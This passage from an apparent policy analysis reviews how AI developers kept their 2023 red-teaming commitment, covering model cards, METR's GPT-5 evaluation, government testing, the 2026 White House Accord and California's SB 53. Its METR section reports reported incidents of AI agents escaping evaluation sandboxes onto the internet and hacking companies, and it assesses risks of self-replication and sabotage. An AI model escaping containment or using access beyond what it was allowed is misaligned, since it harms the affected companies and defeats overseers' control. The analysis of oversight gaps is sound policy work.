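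Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) now serves this purpose, and it is long and fairly informative. In the July 23 version, the company says that it uses internal and external red-teaming to look for deception, ways around its safeguards, and misuse such as fraud, and that UK AISI, CAISI and METR have all tested its models. Beside this passage, Anthropic cites the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, two pledges made in Seoul, and the Trusted Tech Alliance, but not the White House commitments. This does not show that Anthropic has dropped them, since the pledges overlap heavily and the company lists its voluntary commitments separately.

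Anthropic introduces its methods, including red-teaming, with "we may employ the following techniques", so the passage lists options and doesn't record what the company did for any particular model. That information is in the system cards. Outside evaluators work through an API, the interface that ordinary software developers use, while Anthropic runs its own tests inside its infrastructure. Through an API, a tester can send prompts and read the answers but normally can't inspect the model's inner workings.

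Anthropic now says more about its work with Thorn than it did in its reply to Heikkilä. It used Thorn's advice on the signs of child grooming to update the filters that screen conversations, train its models further, and design later tests. These details show how an outsider's advice changed the product, but not how often the model still fails. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, subject to review by independent outside parties, which Commitment 1 never required.

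### Late reports and short tests

In spring 2025, two of the first seven signatories released important models without the safety documents that usually came with them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on March 25 without a model card. The company told TechCrunch that it had already red-teamed the model and would publish a card once the release was no longer "experimental". A short card followed in mid-April. The July 2023 text makes no exception for experimental releases, but sets no deadline for the reports. Google therefore published later than is normal in the industry, but only arguably broke its promise.

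OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get one. Whether this broke the 2023 promise depends on whether "current industry frontier" means the frontier in July 2023 or on the day of release, which the promise left unclear. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, so OpenAI had to publish a report under the first reading, but not under the second, because stronger models were already on the market.

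The same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. As with GPT-4o a year earlier, both accounts could be true, and Commitment 1 sets no minimum to judge them against.

### METR's evaluation and the testing incidents of 2026

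METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI had given METR access to the model about four weeks before release and let it read the model's reasoning traces, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by spreading copies of itself, speeding up AI research or sabotaging its developer. The evaluation was much fuller than the informal pilots METR had described earlier.

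METR also disclosed, to its credit, that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. Readers cannot know whether OpenAI would have approved a damning report, although the approval does not make the findings wrong.

A year later, testing itself had become a hazard. According to the Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI agents' covert cooperation*, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked into companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports four such cases at Anthropic, all of which began in evaluation environments, and says Meta also disclosed a testing incident.

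The companies reported these incidents themselves, providing a kind of public evidence that was scarce in 2024. The incidents also expose a gap in Commitment 1, which treats testing purely as a protection and has no rule on how to contain a model during a test or whom to tell if it gets out.

### The government's unpublished test

Much of the new outside access in the United States goes through one small Commerce Department office, which has changed its name twice. As US AISI, it signed what Wccftech's *Sovereign AI plays officially arrive* calls "first-of-their-kind" testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It became CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in June 2025. By November 2026 it was CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had signed an order on September 29, 2026, telling federal agencies to write "super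 intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the latest name follows that wording.

In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the office early versions of their models to assess before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. Four of the first seven signatories, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, now had such an agreement. The change matters most for Microsoft, because Wang and colleagues could not tell from its public documents whether outside experts tested its models at all.

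The White House was meanwhile preparing a broader testing arrangement. daily.dev's *US government agency to safety test frontier AI models before release* links the plan partly to worries about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Trump signed an executive order on June 2, and the administration finished the resulting framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, before a model is released, the government would measure how well it can carry out cyberattacks. Companies can decline to take part.

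Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4, but would not release it to the public. Fortune reported the decision under the headline *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Two days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy too. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the federal government "priority access" to frontier models.

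A decent argument for some of this secrecy is that if the government published its test questions, a developer could train a model to do well on them, and criminals might learn from them. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which models it had tested, what result would worry it, and what would happen next. Without those facts, an outsider who hears that a model took the federal test cannot tell whether it did well. In 2024, Nonnecke complained that the companies wrote their own tests. The government wrote this one, but the public can't see the questions or what counts as passing.

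The framework is also narrow. Stanciuc describes only cybersecurity tests, which would cover one of the five risk areas in the long version of Commitment 1.

In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI, the tester, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News carried the story (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

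The companies still do not control CAISI, so in that sense it remains an outside tester, but politics could affect its findings. The White House negotiates with the same companies, and the government is also a customer. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies that signed agreements with the Pentagon over the use of their models. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court after the defense secretary labeled it a "supply chain risk". Readers would therefore have some reason to suspect political influence in a harsh report on Anthropic or a mild one on OpenAI, even if the report were fair.

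### The Accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia had all made the 2023 commitments. The sixth company was Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the terms, under which each company must have four layers of control:

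1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

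The Accord overlaps with Commitment 1 without replacing it.

| | Commitment 1 (2023) | Accord (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Company staff and outside experts probe the model | Company staff monitor the model, and an outsider assesses the controls |
| Who chooses and pays the outsider? | Not stated | The company |
| When? | Before release, in the fact sheet | During training and deployment |
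| Which risks? | Biological, chemical and radiological; cyber; tool use; self-replication; societal | Cyber, biological and chemical; models entering systems in unintended ways |
| What must the company publish? | Its red-teaming and safety procedures | Nothing specified |
| What if a test goes badly? | Not stated | The company must fix the problem, under a board committee's oversight |
| What if a company breaks its word? | No penalty | No penalty |

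The biggest advance is in the third layer. Commitment 1 promised outside evaluation of models but no independent verification, while the Accord at least promises that an outsider will check the company's own safety work. The duty to fix problems is also new.

But an audit of controls can miss what red-teaming would find. Suppose a company has a filter meant to stop its chatbot from helping with nerve agents. An auditor might confirm that the filter is running, that staff review its alerts, and that the board hears about failures, without trying to get a recipe out of the chatbot. If the filter is easy to fool, the company could pass the audit with a dangerous product. The Accord allows for an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire someone to attack the model, but it doesn't have to.

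The company also picks the outsider. Businesses hire their own financial auditors too, but those auditors answer to professional standards and regulators, and the Accord has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues worry about this kind of commercial influence. According to a summary of their paper, they cite the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX as evidence of what can go wrong when a manufacturer certifies too much of its own work. They also want audits to cover broader social harms, such as addiction and encouragement of self-harm, which the Accord's list of risks does not include.

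The Accord is a step back on disclosure from 2023, when the companies promised to tell the public how they tested. The signatories declared that the four layers would give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". But the auditor reports to the board, and none of the terms that webindia123 and Mascellino describe requires a company to publish any of the findings.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

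Amazon, Inflection and Microsoft did not sign the Accord, and the White House listed the same six signatories when it reported on the Accord in December. Of the first seven companies, only these three earned no point for external red-teaming in the study by Wang and colleagues. The new promise of an outside check therefore does not bind the companies whose outside testing was hardest to confirm, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISSI.

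### Auditors by December 31

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the White House announced some on December 3, 2026, after a meeting with the six companies. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

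Steps with deadlines are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which did not require the companies to report back. On January 1, an outsider can check whether Meta has hired an auditor.

Oddly, though, the companies are to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. The phrase "internal standards" suggests that each company will write its own. If so, Nonnecke's exam problem returns, because an outsider would be grading an exam that the company wrote.

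Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is also no deadline for auditors to finish. Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor. A company could meet every deadline by the end of January without completing an audit.

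### What the law requires

California has made part of the 2023 disclosure promise binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which they used outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including late publication. But SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests and does not require outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by saying so. The law therefore probably does not count as the regulation on "substantially the same issues" that would release the signatories from their promise.

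Members of Congress have proposed bills that would set up federal evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but none had become law by early December 2026.
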